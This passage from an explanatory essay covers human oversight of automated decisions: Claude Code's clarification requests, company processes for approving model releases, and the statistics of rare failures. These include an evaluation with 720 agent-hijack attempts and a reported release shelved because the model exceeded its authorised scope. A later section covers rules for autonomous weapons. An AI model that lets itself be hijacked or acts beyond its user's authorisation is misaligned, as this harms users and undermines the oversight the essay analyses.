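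The agent can also decide to ask the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. The off-switch game favors this behavior for an uncertain machine. But the study doesn't show that Claude Code stopped at the right moments, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask.

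### Releasing a model

Deciding whether to release a new model is more like a launch decision than like approving a command. Developers usually have weeks to test, a delay rarely ends the chance to release, and one decision exposes a great many people to whatever the tests missed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gave the decision to the company's leadership. An internal safety group reviewed the test results and made a recommendation, and the board could reverse leadership's decision. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave comparable decisions to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. At both companies, the people who made the decision were also responsible for the company's revenue.

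A company that bears only part of the loss from a failed release may go ahead at a lower probability of success than the public would accept. If success brings a gain of 100 and failure a loss of 300, a release is worthwhile when the probability of success is above 0.75. A company that receives the whole gain but suffers only a third of the loss will want to release above 0.5. Fear of lawsuits or a ruined reputation raises the company's threshold towards the public's, and a rival's imminent release lowers it.

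The test results that reach these leaders are also weaker evidence about rare failures than they seem. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Even if the attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4 per cent would have produced no successes about one time in eighteen. They were not independent, because the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so the result is less informative than 720 separate attempts would have been.

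If an agent exceeds its user's authorisation once in 10,000 tasks, a laboratory would need about 30,000 realistic test tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this happen at least once. Customers who gave the agent a million tasks a day would see it about a hundred times a day.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to that report, the bad news reached people who could stop the release, and they did. Before the *Challenger* launch, it had not reached the people who could act on it. Delaying the release was fairly safe, though not completely, since a company can go on using an unreleased model internally. Releasing a model's files for public download calls for a higher threshold than releasing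 a hosted model, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but nobody can recall downloaded files.

In the same month, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. This gives outsiders information but no vote. Its value will depend on whether the evaluators see the results before the release decision and can take an objection to the board or the public without permission from the managers they disagree with. Otherwise, evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill could be in much the same position as Thiokol, which had an important customer to please before the *Challenger* launch.

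### Weapons that lose their link

Jamming may cut off an attack drone from its pilot seconds before it reaches its target. That leaves little time to wait, whereas a laboratory can wait for another test and a Waymo car that loses its connection can pull over. In the war in Ukraine, where both sides have jammed each other's drones heavily, some engineers have moved the last part of the decision onto the weapon, with software that tracks a target the pilot has already chosen and finishes the attack without him. Others have connected the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which unreels in flight and isn't affected by radio jamming. This lets the pilot see and decide until the end, but it reduces the drone's range somewhat.

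Simple rules for what a weapon should do when it loses its link to its commanders work badly. If it always breaks off its attack, the enemy can stop every attack by jamming the link. If it may choose targets freely, it has the most authority when its commanders know least about what it is doing. As with Eisenhower's advance permissions, nobody can be sure whether a lost link means enemy action or an ordinary fault.

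A permission to attack that expires avoids the worst outcomes of both options. Suppose the pilot is 98 per cent sure of the target when the link fails, and that this confidence falls by three percentage points a minute as people and vehicles move. If a wrongful attack does nine times as much harm as a rightful one does good, attacking is justified only when confidence is above 90 per cent, so the weapon should break off after about two minutes and forty seconds. The permission could last much longer against a warship at sea, and might last only seconds on a busy street.

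The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary, and a person need not approve every shot. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or seek further instructions. Most new weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against very fast or very large attacks. The directive therefore puts most of the human judgement into the design and the orders, as the rules for destroying a stray rocket do.

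Governments have also negotiated in Geneva, under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the member states told a group of experts to prepare elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The group works by consensus, so each state has a veto. As in a launch poll, the more parties can object, the more likely one will. Negotiators can revise a text to win over an objector, but the new wording tends to leave the difficult cases open.

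### Human judgement over each use of force

The best argument for having a person approve each attack is that the decision often depends on things that a weapon's designers can't specify beforehand. A soldier may be trying to surrender, or a man carrying a tube may be a plumber. The laws of war also require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. That advantage changes during a battle, and a commander usually has better information about it than a drone does. If something goes wrong, a court or an inquiry can ask an officer why he gave the order.

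Approval has these benefits only if the person has time and some information that the software lacks. An operator who has ten seconds to look at the same blurred image as the software, with many more requests waiting, is in a worse position than Anthropic's testers were. His approval would make someone accountable for the attack, but it would not make a mistake much less likely.

Delegating the decision to fire is easier to justify when people would be too slow and the targets are easy to tell apart. A ship under attack by several missiles at once may have less than a minute to respond, and few friendly or civilian craft approach at that speed. But the Patriot losses showed that a system suited to a heavy attack can be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are nearby, so permission to delegate should depend on the situation as well as the weapon.

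The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has held a middle position since 2021. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the kind of target and on the duration, location and scale of their use. Supporters of delegation can accept much of this. The main disagreement is over weapons that target people, because some supporters think software could eventually make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers.

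That may prove true on average, but there is still a reason for caution. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 weapons and each has a 2 per cent chance of choosing a wrong target. If their errors are independent, about 20 will choose wrongly, and very rarely more than 35. If they all run the same software and the errors come from one shared fault, usually none will choose wrongly, but in one operation in fifty all 1,000 will. Soldiers make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one at the same time. A commander who sends ten weapons first and checks the results before sending more will lose some speed but find such a fault after at most ten wrong attacks.
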